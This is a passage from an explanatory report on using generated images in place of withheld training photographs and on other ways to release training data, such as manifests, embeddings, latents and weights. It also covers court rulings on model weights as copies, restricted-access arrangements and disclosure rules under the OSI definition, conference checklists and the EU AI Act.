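Some accuracy is lost before the model generates anything. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compressed real ImageNet photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5's compressor, decoded them, and trained a classifier on the results. Its accuracy on untouched photographs was 70.5%, against 73.0% for a classifier trained on the originals. When the classifiers could use only fine detail, the gap was larger, at 37.6% against 51.6%.

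Generators also draw some subjects badly, and a classifier trained on those pictures learns the mistakes. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023), Fan, Chen and colleagues list, for each of three generators, 40 ImageNet categories that it handled poorly. Tiger cats and vine snakes appear on more than one list. Geng and colleagues found that generated pictures of an Airbus A320, which has one engine on each wing, often had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels.

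Generated pictures contain traces of their generator even when they look right to people. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a classifier that identified with 100% accuracy which of four generators had made a picture. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that neural networks easily distinguish real pictures from generated ones, even when both show the same content and the generator is recent.

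### How guidance reduces variety

At each denoising step, many text-to-image models make one prediction with the caption, f_c, and one without it, f_u. The software combines them:

f = f_u + s(f_c − f_u)

The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 1, the result is the prediction with the caption. Higher values exaggerate the caption's effect, so images generated from a goldfish prompt show more obvious goldfish but also look more alike.

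Fan and colleagues measured the effect on training. For each setting, they generated 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet's 1,000 categories with Stable Diffusion, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on real photographs. They also used an existing classifier to measure how recognisable the pictures were and how much pictures of the same category differed.

| Guidance scale | Recognisability | Variety | Accuracy on real photographs |
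|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.484 | 0.800 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 0.573 | 0.757 | 55.0% |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.675 | 51.1% |
| 7.5 | 0.725 | 0.632 | 40.4% |
| 10 | 0.730 | 0.621 | 33.6% |

A common default guidance scale for Stable Diffusion is 7.5, because people usually want a picture that matches the prompt closely. Samples made to look good in a paper will therefore probably be a poor training set. A laboratory that expects others to train on its samples should publish a set made at low guidance.

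### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Fan and colleagues then tested whether training on more generated images could make up for the difference. The next table shows results on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of real test photographs. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 2, using prompts based on captions of real ImageNet photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 |
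|---|---|
| 250,000 real | 45.1% |
| 1 million generated | 45.3% |
| 4 million generated | 52.7% |
| 64 million generated | 55.0% |
| 500,000 real | 55.7% |
| 1.3 million real | 68.8% |

So 64 million generated pictures trained the classifier slightly less well than half a million real ones. The classifier's size explains part of the plateau, since a larger network gained more from the extra pictures. The captions used as prompts also helped the generated pictures, but outsiders may not be able to write such captions because doing so requires the real photographs. With only category names as prompts, the classifier trained on 64 million pictures scored 46.0%.

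Generated pictures did better on tests unlike ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, a classifier trained on 1 million generated pictures scored 52.9%, compared with 40.3% for one trained on 1 million real photographs. The prompts for the generated pictures used 80 standard templates, some of which ask for a sketch or a painting, which probably explains much of the gain.

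The researchers also trained CLIP models on captions from LAION-400M, of which 371 million were still usable after link rot. Training with a generated picture for each caption gave an average score of 48.8% over 15 tests, compared with 65.7% for the real pictures. Training on only 16 million real pairs gave 49.8%.

Some earlier studies had reported more favorable results for generated pictures. In one, a model trained on pictures generated for particular tasks beat a CLIP model trained on LAION's whole English list. Geng and colleagues argue that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using generated pictures, because only the generated ones were chosen to suit the tasks. Since Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been trained on LAION images, they searched the same list for real pictures relevant to each of five recognition tasks. They then adapted a CLIP model with either those pictures or ones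 generated by Stable Diffusion.

The gap between real and generated pictures was largest in identifying aircraft models. CLIP scored 64.9% before adaptation, 68.7% after training on 139,000 generated pictures, and 82.7% after training on 139,000 real ones. Matching the result from 15,000 real pictures took 500,000 generated ones. Generated pictures did not clearly beat real ones on any of the five tasks.

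To find out why, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to add noise to the real photographs and remove it again. The photographs kept most of their content but picked up blurs and other faults typical of the generator. Even slight damage of this kind lowered accuracy on the aircraft task. But photographs with fairly heavy damage still made better training data than fully generated pictures, so wrong content must also be part of the problem.

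A laboratory that withholds its images also prevents outsiders from searching them in this way. Geng and colleagues accept that generated samples may then be the only way to obtain some of what the model learned. Outsiders can still search an openly licensed collection for relevant pictures, and the aircraft result suggests that a few thousand suitable photographs could be more useful than a very large set of samples.

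### Newer generators can make worse training sets

Fan and colleagues thought that generated images might overtake real ones as generators improved. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025 and found the opposite trend. They used each generator to make 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet categories, with only the category name as the prompt, and trained a classifier on each generator's images. The table shows some of the results.

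| Source of the training images | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures learned to recognise Qwen-Image's version of each category almost perfectly, but that version was too narrow to help with real photographs. Newer generators tend to centre the object in front of a plain or blurred background. The same decline appeared when the researchers trained models to locate and outline objects.

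Short prompts put models built to follow long ones at a disadvantage. When the researchers instead used detailed captions of real photographs, the pictures became more varied and the newer generators did much better, although fine textures hardly improved. The researchers also describe one low guidance setting, whereas Fan and colleagues had found that the best value differs between generators. The table is therefore better evidence of what these models produce by default than of the best training set they could produce.

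*GenSyn10* (2026) presents 60,000 generated pictures in the same ten categories as CIFAR-10, and classifiers trained on the real CIFAR-10 identified up to 96.86% of them correctly. This shows that the pictures are recognisable, but the results for Qwen-Image are a good reason to check whether a classifier trained on them would also recognise real photographs.

### Mixing generated and real images

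The studies so far mostly trained classifiers. Aubin and colleagues tested this subject more directly by training image generators. They mixed ImageNet photographs with pictures from FLUX.2-klein-4B in six proportions, trained one model on each mix, and compared each model's output with real ImageNet photographs. Variety here means how much ten pictures made from the same prompt differ.

| Share of generated images | FID (lower is better) | Variety |
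|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 7.2 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 15.0 | 0.47 |

Real images made up only a quarter of the best mix, but removing them doubled the FID and reduced variety by a fifth. The generated images came from a model trained on much broader data, so they may have added information that ImageNet lacks. Images that a laboratory generated with a model trained only on the withheld images would not have that advantage.

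Research on specialised images comes closer to that situation. *Grounding Synthetic Data Generation With Vision and Language Models* (2026) trained generators on 80,182 real samples, then used their output to train models that map land cover. Models trained on generated data did slightly worse than those trained on real data, and models trained on both did best. *MorphGen* (2025) found a similar pattern with cell images. A classifier that had to tell apart ten experimental treatments scored 67.7% when trained on real images, 54% on generated ones and 71.2% on both. In *CLUE* (2025), replacing up to 20% of the real images with generated ones consistently improved a classifier.

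Adding generated images to real ones doesn't always help. When Geng and colleagues added them to 139,000 real aircraft photographs, accuracy was well below what the photographs alone gave. Fan and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks as the real collection grows. With 1 million captions, the average score of their CLIP models rose from 9.9% to 16.5% when each caption had both a real and a generated image, but with 371 million captions it rose only from 65.7% to 66.1%. Generated images seem most useful to a group that has some real images but not enough, provided the task doesn't depend on details the generator gets wrong.

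### Datasets made with commercial generators

Many developers now train open image models on the output of stronger commercial ones, a method called distillation. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls it a "rapidly dominant paradigm". The companies' terms may forbid it, but the resulting datasets are easy to find. *Pico-Banana-400K* (2025) describes one such dataset and compares it with several others.

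| Dataset | Approximate size | Commercial generator | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT-4o-Image | 91,000 | GPT-4o | 45,000 pictures from text and 46,000 edits |
| Echo-4o-Image | 179,000 | GPT-4o | Fantasy scenes, combinations of several pictures, complex instructions |
| Pico-Banana-400K | 400,000 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) | Edits of real photographs |
| GPT-Image-Edit-1.5M | 1.5 million | gpt-image-1 | New versions of edits from three earlier datasets |

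*ShareGPT-4o-Image* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used the first of these to train Janus-Pro, an open model, for six hours on eight processors. The model's score rose from 0.76 to 0.80 on GenEval and from 84.12 to 85.71 on DPG-Bench. One person compared its pictures with the original model's for 52 prompts, and preferred the new ones in 52% of cases and the old ones in 21%. One person's preferences are weak evidence, but they agree with the test scores.

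The training also taught Janus-Pro to edit pictures, which it couldn't do before. It scored 3.26 out of 5 on ImgEdit-Bench, slightly ahead of open editors trained on at least ten times as many editing examples. GPT-4o itself scores 4.20 on this test, according to *OpenGPT-4o-Image* (2025), so the smaller model learned only part of GPT-4o's editing ability.

*Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that generated pictures are useful for training even though real ones are plentiful and still of higher quality. Generated pictures can fill gaps by showing things that photographs rarely or never show, such as exactly eight red apples or a train made of playing cards. They can also match their captions more closely, because they contain fewer stray objects. If GPT-4o drew three watches when the prompt asked for four, the researchers corrected the caption and kept the picture.

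They report that their dataset improved several open models. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the GenEval benchmark, since many of the dataset's prompts closely resemble GenEval's.

These datasets add to real training data rather than replacing it. Janus-Pro had finished its main training before it was trained on any of the 91,000 examples. The datasets also reveal very little about what GPT-4o was trained on. The collectors chose the prompts, and Ye and colleagues chose subjects that are rare in ordinary collections, so the number of pictures of a subject doesn't show how common it was in OpenAI's data. GPT-4o often puts objects in front of a clean background without being asked, and an outsider can't tell whether this tendency comes from the original training pictures or from later adjustments to the model.

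### Training on outputs again and again

If other groups train models on the harbour laboratory's samples, then publish samples from those models for others to train on, each new model is a step further from the original photographs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls the resulting decline in performance "model collapse" and describes it as inevitable when no real data enters the process.

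A simple calculation shows how a rare subject can disappear. Suppose 1,000 of the laboratory's 100,000 training images show lighthouses, and every model draws lighthouses only 80% as often as they appear in its training set. If each new training set also has 100,000 images and a share α of them are real, the number of lighthouses after n + 1 generations is

q_{n+1} = 1,000α + 0.8(1 − α)q_n

The 80% is invented, but the formula shows how much difference the real images make:

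| Generations | No real images | 10% real | 25% real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 800 | 820 | 850 |
| 2 | 640 | 690 | 760 |
| 5 | 328 | 482 | 654 |
| 10 | 107 | 381 | 627 |
| Long run | 0 | 357 | 625 |

In this example, lighthouses eventually disappear from the training set if it contains no real images. Keeping a fixed share of real images prevents this, but the number of lighthouses still settles at a lower level than in the original set.

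Actual models make more complicated errors. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) repeatedly trained a diffusion model on ten-dimensional artificial data. When only 10% of each new training set was fresh real data, the output spread steadily further beyond the original distribution. A collapsing model can therefore produce more things that were never in the data, as well as fewer rare ones.

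Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough to keep repeated training stable. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which a substantial share of real data is enough, and other work in which keeping all the earlier data only delays the decline. According to *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a small share of generated data does serious damage in some studies, while others avoid collapse completely. The studies differ in whether each generation gets new real images, keeps the old ones or replaces them, which affects the results, so no single percentage is safe for every project.

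Dataset publishers can label generated images, as Aubin and colleagues do in MONET, so that later users can control the proportion of generated to real images in their training data. Users can't do this once generated images are circulating as ordinary photographs.

### What the second group can do with the samples

The group checking the harbour laboratory's paper can use the samples to test whether the code runs, to compare two training methods on the same pictures, and to supplement a small collection of real images. It still needs real photographs to test the trained model. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* describes a classifier that researchers deliberately trained to label generated pictures correctly and real ones incorrectly. Testing it only on generated pictures would not have revealed the fault. Ordinary training would almost never produce such an extreme case,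 but the Qwen-Image results show that a large gap can arise unintentionally.

The samples are a poor basis for reproducing the paper's score, because a worse result could be due to worse training data. The laboratory could remove much of this uncertainty by also training a model on the published samples and reporting both scores. Suppose its model reaches an FID of 8 with the original images and 15 with the samples. If a second group also gets about 15 with the samples, it has reproduced one of the laboratory's results and has good evidence that the code works as described. It still cannot verify the score of 8 without the original images.

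## Releasing captions, features, fingerprints or model weights

Besides samples, a laboratory can publish the model's weights or information it derives from each withheld picture, such as a checksum, a caption or an embedding. The more of a picture someone can recover from a release, the more likely the release is to count as a copy. The table orders the options by how much someone can recover, for a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels.

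| Release | Size for one image | What someone could recover |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 checksum | 64 characters | Nothing |
| Caption | Usually 10 to 100 words | The subject, and sometimes the layout |
| CLIP embedding | 512 or 768 numbers in common versions | The subject, the style and a rough composition |
| Stable Diffusion latent | 16,384 numbers | A close copy |
| Model weights | No fixed amount | Usually nothing recognisable, but a near-copy if the model memorised the image |

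### Checksums and manifests

SHA-256, a standard checksum method, gives a file of any size a 64-character code. Nobody can reconstruct the picture from the code, so the code is not a copy of it. Two groups can confirm that they hold the same file by comparing codes, without exchanging the file.

In the earlier example of two groups that downloaded the same list, published checksums would have let them identify the 52 million images they had in common. The checksums for all 100 million images on the list would take up only about 3.2 GB.

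Researchers usually publish checksums in a manifest, a table with one row per file. Hill's study of six commercial image services has a manifest for its 200 input pictures. Each row gives the picture's source identifier, checksum, dimensions and licence, and a flag for whether Hill may redistribute it. The public archive contains 150 of the pictures: 100 photographs from COCO and 50 images that Hill generated. It includes 29 photographs under no-derivatives licences because Hill shares them unchanged.

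The other 50 are CelebA portraits, which Hill is not allowed to share. The manifest's identifiers for them point to a public copy of the collection on Hugging Face. This works only while someone else keeps that copy online, and it is unclear whether it should be there, because CelebA bans redistribution.

Publishing a manifest stops a laboratory from quietly changing its list of training files later. If the laboratory shows its images to an outside inspector three years after publication, the inspector can confirm that they are the files it listed. The manifest cannot prove that the laboratory trained on those files, or that it listed every file it trained on.

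The harbour photographer could find her picture in a manifest only if she had the exact file that the laboratory downloaded. If her website displays a smaller version, her full-size original would not match. Perceptual hashes would help her because they give similar codes to pictures that look similar, though they sometimes match two different pictures.

### Captions and measurements

A caption such as "fishing boats in the harbour at dawn" describes a photograph, but a reader can't reconstruct the photograph from it. The caption may still be protected as a text, particularly if it is long and a picture agency wrote it. Machine-written captions largely avoid this problem, unless the captioning model transcribes something protected, such as a poem on a poster.

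Outsiders can use captions to count subjects or to prompt a model for new pictures, but they can't check a caption's accuracy without seeing the original picture.

Measurements have a similar limit. Hill publishes scores for how much each picture returned by an image service differs from the original, even where the licence rules out sharing the picture itself. The main analysis needs only two of these scores per picture, so readers can recalculate its result without seeing the images. In that analysis, a simple program named the right service 51.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

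But they can't tell from the scores whether Hill measured the right thing. An early draft reported that Google's Gemini had inverted the brightness of one photograph in 4 of 15 attempts. Hill looked at the pictures while preparing a figure and found that the software had loaded the photograph sideways. Gemini had turned it upright, and comparing the result with the sideways original had produced the strange scores. Hill withdrew two experiments and found that 28 of the 100 pictures used in the pilot studies were wrongly rotated. A reader with only the scores would probably have missed the mistake.

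### Embeddings

A CLIP embedding of 768 numbers is about a thousandth as long as the image's list of pixel values, but it still contains information about the picture. In 2016, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox recovered colours and rough outlines of images from the upper layers of a recognition network. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, released in 2022, has a decoder that can turn a photograph's CLIP embedding into pictures with the same subject and style but different details.

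Embeddings from face recognition programs can be more sensitive. Researchers have used them to reconstruct faces that the programs accept as the original person, so publishing the embeddings may be a privacy problem even if it is not a copyright one.

Given the embedding of a harbour photograph, a decoder might produce an image of different fishing boats in similar light. Copyright protects the photographer's particular picture, not its subject or general style, so a single embedding is probably not a copy. No court seems to have ruled on this.

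"Features" can also mean something much larger. Hill compared pictures using DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. It divides each picture into a grid of 37 by 37 patches and gives 768 numbers for every patch:

37 × 37 × 768 = 1,051,392

That is more than the 786,432 pixel values in a 512 by 512 image. A release of this size could preserve far more of a picture than one embedding, so before publishing it, a laboratory should test what a decoder can rebuild from it. Hill releases only the distances calculated from these features.

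With ordinary embeddings, outsiders can search for near-duplicates. The harbour photographer could probably find her picture even if her website had resized it, and researchers could check whether test photographs had leaked into the training set. They could also download some of the pictures that are still online and recalculate their embeddings. If these matched the released ones, the researchers would have more reason to trust the rest. But they couldn't train the image model from embeddings.

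A laboratory can also publish statistics for the whole training set, such as the averages and covariance matrix that FID needs. Averages over a million pictures reveal practically nothing about any one of them, but another group can use these statistics to measure how far its own model's output is from the withheld images.

### Latents

Stable Diffusion's encoder divides each side of an image by 8 and keeps four numbers for every remaining position:

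Pixels: 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432

Latent: 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384

The latent has 48 times fewer numbers than the image, but anyone can download the decoder and use it to rebuild a close copy. The copy mainly loses fine detail, such as small text and distant faces. At two bytes per number, the latent takes up 32 KB, roughly the size of a heavily compressed JPEG of the same picture. Some newer encoders discard less. Mage-Flow's encoder, for example, reduces the number of values only sixfold.

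Courts treat compressed and reduced versions of works as copies. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), its judgment in GEMA v. OpenAI, the Munich regional court LG München I cites earlier rulings on MP3 files and thumbnail pictures. German courts ask whether people can perceive a work from its fixed form, either directly or through further steps such as playing it on a device. A latent seems to meet that test, because anyone can run the decoder to turn it into an image. The US Copyright Act similarly counts a fixed form as a copy if people can perceive the work from it "with the aid of a machine or device".

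No court appears to have ruled on a published set of latents, but a laboratory should assume that it needs the same permission as for the images, because a short program can turn the latents back into pictures. A laboratory could argue that nobody can look at a latent and that it publishes them only for training, but this argument is weak outside Japan. It might help in Japan, where the purpose of the use is central and few people would view latents for enjoyment.

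Latents are nearly as useful as the pictures for a model that trains on them. Another group can rerun the training with the same encoder and decode the latents to audit what they show, but changing the resolution or the encoder would reduce quality.

### Are weights a copy? The London ruling

Courts in London and Munich ruled on model weights a week apart in November 2025, with different results.

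In the London case, Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It dropped its claim about the model's output after Stability blocked the prompts in question. The remaining copyright claim was about the weights.

UK law forbids people to import or distribute an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". This can include an article made abroad, if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights fitted this description because Stability had copied photographs to make them. It did not argue that the weights contained the photographs.

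In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice accepted part of this argument. She held that an article can be intangible, so a file on a cloud server can be an infringing copy, but only if it contains a copy of the work or once did. In an earlier case, a memory chip had been an infringing copy only for the moment when it held the copied data. Training on Getty's photographs had altered Stable Diffusion's weights, but in her view the weights had never stored any of the photographs.

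She accepted an expert's comparison of file sizes. The LAION-5B images take up about 220 TB when downloaded, and the weights of an early Stable Diffusion model take up 3.44 GB, so the weights can't store every image. The comparison doesn't rule out that they store some, since about 105,000 latents of 32 KB each would fit into 3.44 GB.

Experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of memorised images. But there was no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's works, and Getty did not claim it had. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether a model's weights are a copy of an image it has memorised.

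### The Munich rulings

GEMA, a German music collecting society, had evidence of memorisation when it sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked OpenAI's chatbot simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, and it returned recognisable versions of the lyrics without searching the web.

OpenAI argued that users can provoke such output. As an example, it produced lines from two of the songs by giving the chatbot 13 small puzzles and having it join the answers. LG München I thought this example helped GEMA, whose own prompts had been far simpler. The judges also thought the lyrics were too long and complex to match by coincidence.

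The court held that the memorised lyrics were reproductions because they were fixed in the model's parameters and people could make them perceptible again. EU law covers copying "in any form", so it did not matter that the lyrics existed only as values spread across the parameters, with no separate record of each song that anyone could identify. The mining exception covered copies made while preparing the training data, but not the copies that remained in the model.

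On 31 July 2026, the same court extended this reasoning to a music generator in GEMA v. Suno. It ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works as parameters and to stop offering the model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* adds that offering the model and its app was itself an infringement of the right of communication to the public.

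The Munich judges in the Suno case compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file and found that it contained the works, while in London nobody claimed that the photographs were in the model. Because of this difference, The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the Munich judges directly contradicted the London ruling. A court could accept both results by treating weights as a copy of only the pictures they have memorised, which is close to the US Copyright Office's view. It is unclear whether an English judge would regard a picture spread across millions of weights as "stored".

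### The appeals

Neither November ruling is final. Joanna Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice), she called the point novel and important and accepted that reasonable lawyers may differ on it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The court does not appear to have published a judgment by early December. Taylor Wessing (2026) suggests that it could reach the same result for different reasons, especially if it is willing to consult the parliamentary debates on the Act.

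The OpenAI case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described it as still under appeal in August, and Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court GEMA v OpenAI* notes that the EU's Court of Justice could become involved.

### Publishing an image model's weights

Neither November ruling treats the harbour laboratory's model weights as a copy if the model has memorised nothing recognisable. If it has memorised the harbour photograph, the weights are a copy of that photograph under the Munich court's reasoning. The laboratory could not then rely on Germany's research exception to put the weights on a public website, because the exception permits sharing only with a limited circle of people.

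The laboratory should therefore test for memorised pictures before it publishes. It can start with duplicated pictures, especially unusual ones that share few patterns with the rest, which the experts in the Getty case presumed to be the most at risk. The test should generate many pictures per prompt. According to Reed Smith, GEMA entered some prompts more than 100 times, and the court still held Suno responsible for the results. Even a thorough test can miss a memorised picture, and nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. A company that runs its model on its own servers can at least block a prompt, as Stability did.

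If Getty wins its appeal, testing for memorisation may not be enough in the UK, because Getty's argument doesn't depend on whether the model memorised images. The High Court found that downloading the weights in the UK would count as importation, but using a model on a foreign server would not. Taylor Wessing also expects hosted models to fall outside the ruling, which would give Stability a way to avoid it. Such a rule would favour companies that keep their weights private over researchers who publish them for others to test.

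A university might still have a defence against Getty's argument, which requires that making the weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. The UK research exception permits copying for non-commercial analysis, though the defence would be weaker if the university released the weights for commercial use. In Germany, keeping the model on a foreign server may not avoid liability, since the Suno ruling treats offering the model to the public in Germany as an infringement.

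Outsiders can examine a model most thoroughly when a laboratory publishes its weights together with a manifest. They can run the model, look up a training picture and compare it with the output. But this also makes infringement easier to prove. LG München I explained that when the training data is known, comparing it with the output can establish memorisation, and that otherwise researchers have to rely on statistical signs. A cautious university lawyer might therefore advise publishing the weights without the manifest, although a photographer would need the manifest to find her picture.

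## Restricted access and written descriptions of the data

A laboratory that can't publish its training images may still be able to show them to selected people, or let outsiders run programs on them without taking copies away. Failing that, it can describe the images in writing. Several laws and professional rules now call for a description, but they differ greatly in how much detail it must include.

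### Sending the images on request

In the simplest arrangement, a researcher writes to the laboratory, explains the project and signs an agreement. The agreement usually names the people who may use the files, limits them to one purpose, bans sharing them and sets a date for deleting them. He et al. offer some of their pictures of famous characters in roughly this way.

Such an agreement suits laws that allow researchers to share data so that others can check their work, such as Germany's section 60d(4) and Singapore's section 244. Where no such law applies, having the recipient sign an agreement doesn't help much, because the photographer still hasn't given permission.

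Requests for data often fail. In 2022, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak reported on 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they would share their data. When asked, 14% of the authors replied and about 7% sent data. Vines and colleagues (2014) asked for the data behind 516 biology papers and found that the odds of a dataset still existing fell by 17% with each year of the paper's age. Image laboratories may be better able to supply data, since their files usually sit on shared servers, but they also have more legal reasons to refuse.

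A laboratory that restricts access to its data needs someone to answer requests for years after the paper appears. It also chooses who gets the files, so it may turn down a hostile critic or someone without a university post.

### Gated downloads

Under gated access, researchers fill in a standard form instead of making an individual request. To get Manga109, the collection of Japanese comics, they apply, state their affiliation and accept the terms. Companies can apply for a smaller set of 87 volumes. Medical archives have stricter requirements. To download MIMIC-CXR, a set of about 377,000 chest X-rays, users must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement.

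Restricting access to a dataset takes little work, since sites such as Hugging Face provide the request forms and can approve applicants automatically. These restrictions mainly exclude companies and people without an institutional affiliation.

But requiring registration does little to solve a copyright problem. Sending a photograph to 5,000 registered strangers is still distribution, and they would hardly count as a delimited circle under German law. Manga109 can share its images with registered users because the artists agreed to it, but a laboratory with unlicensed web photographs has no such agreement.

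### Secure environments

In a secure environment, outsiders work on the data where it is stored. HathiTrust, a digital library of millions of scanned books run by universities, offers one for text through its research centre:

1. The researcher receives a virtual machine, which is a separate computer simulated on the centre's servers.
2. In maintenance mode, the machine can reach the internet, so the researcher can install software. It can't reach the protected books.
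3. In secure mode, the machine can read the books, but it has almost no connection to the outside.
4. Staff review the results before releasing them, to make sure that nobody exports readable copies of the books.

Researchers at member institutions can work on books still in copyright. Others have to make do with the public domain.

The method also works for training on images. In the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, which began in 2016, 126 teams sent in programs that learned from mammograms of about 85,000 women. To protect the women's privacy, the organisers ran the programs themselves and returned the results, without letting any team download the images. The same set-up would suit copyrighted photographs.

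The laboratory largely avoids the problem of distribution because no files leave it. However, EU law might treat letting visitors browse full-size photographs on a remote screen as making them available. It is safer to let researchers submit programs to run on the photographs without viewing them.

An image generator trained in a restricted environment is harder to check before release than most results of book research, such as a table of word counts, which staff can read. The model's weights may contain memorised pictures, and staff can't find these by reading several gigabytes of numbers. They would have to test each model for copies before releasing it, or release only its scores.

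The laboratory also has to provide storage and processors next to the data. This could be very expensive for training, but most of the useful checks need much less. The harbour photographer could submit her picture to a search program and receive the score of the closest match, without seeing anyone else's work. Another group could test for leaked test images in the same way.

### A third party who repeats the experiment

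The laboratory could instead let one trusted outsider rerun the work and report the result. Economists already do this with confidential records. A French agency called cascad runs a paper's code on the same restricted data inside a secure data centre, compares the output with the published tables and issues a certificate.

No comparable service seems to exist for image generators. A certifier could afford to retrain the ImageNet-only model, but probably not Stable Diffusion. For a large model, the certifier could instead confirm that the files match a published manifest, generate new samples from the saved weights and recalculate the scores.

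A rerun confirms that the code and data produce the published number, but the number may still be wrong. Rerunning Hill's software on the sideways photograph, for example, would have given the same misleading score. A certifier should therefore look at a sample of the pictures too. Everyone else has to rely on the certifier's word, which is harder to trust if the laboratory is paying for the check.

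### The definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. A developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it. The developer need not release the data. It must provide enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, including:

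- a complete description of all the training data, including any that can't be shared, with its origin, how the developer selected and labelled it, and how it was processed and filtered
- a list of all publicly available training data and where to get it
- a list of all data available from third parties, including for a fee.

For an image model trained on web photographs, the second item almost requires a link dataset. A laboratory that bought pictures from a stock agency would name the agency and collection, and readers could buy the same pictures.

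The OSI chose not to require the data itself mainly because the law often forbids sharing it. Laws also differ between countries, so a dataset that is legal to publish in one could be illegal in another. If the definition required publication, open-source AI would be limited to subjects with freely shareable data.

Critics think a model released without its training data shouldn't be called open source. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, said the definition erodes the meaning of "open source". The Free Software Foundation holds that a machine-learning application is free only if its training data is free too, although it accepts that there can be good moral reasons to withhold some data, such as medical records. Meta, by contrast, objected because the definition excludes its Llama models.

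The critics are right that a description can't replace the data for inspection. Researchers can't search a description for a leaked test image in the way that programmers can read source code to find out why a program misbehaves. The OSI has a good case on replication, since a full description would let other groups build a similar system. Mozilla found that the OSI's definition requires far more than most developers provide.

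### What conferences ask of authors

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist that appears with the paper. In the 2025 version, authors state whether the paper provides open access to its data and code. They may answer "No" with a reason, and reviewers may not reject a paper for that alone unless the release is central to its contribution. Authors also state whether they have credited the owners of existing datasets and respected their licences. For scraped data, they should give the source's copyright status and terms of service.

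The rules are tighter for papers that present a new dataset. In 2025, the NeurIPS track for such papers required authors to make the data available to reviewers at submission, without reviewers having to ask them for it personally. CVPR, the computer vision conference, has in recent years expected authors who claim a dataset as a contribution to publish it by the deadline for the paper's final version.

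A laboratory that presents a new training method can therefore meet both conferences' requirements without releasing any of its images. This seems reasonable, since a stricter rule would exclude people for obeying copyright law. But a "No" without details is of little use to readers, and the conferences could ask for a manifest or a list of filters instead.

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including developers of open-source models, to publish a summary of the model's training content on an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. A developer who modifies somebody else's model enough to count as its provider has to describe only the data used for the modification.

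Whether an image generator is "general-purpose" depends mainly on its size. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, and they mention text-to-image models specifically. Stable Diffusion 2 took about 200,000 hours on A100 processors, each of which can do about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If they ran at 40% of that speed, the total is

200,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10²²

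which is just under the threshold. The ImageNet-only model comes to about 1% of it, so many university models are too small to be covered.

The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that keeps its model in the laboratory clearly qualifies. If it releases a large model under a licence that allows commercial use, it is hard to argue that the model is solely for research.

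The form covers every stage of training, but the detail varies with the source of the data:

- **Public datasets.** The developer names each large one, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type.
- **Scraped data.** The developer describes its crawlers, the collection period and the kinds of sites, and lists the domain names that supplied the most content, up to the top 10% of all domains. Smaller companies list the top 5% or the top 1,000.
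- **Licensed and other private data.** Little detail is required about licensed data, because the rights holders already know about the deal. Other private datasets need a name only if they are publicly known.
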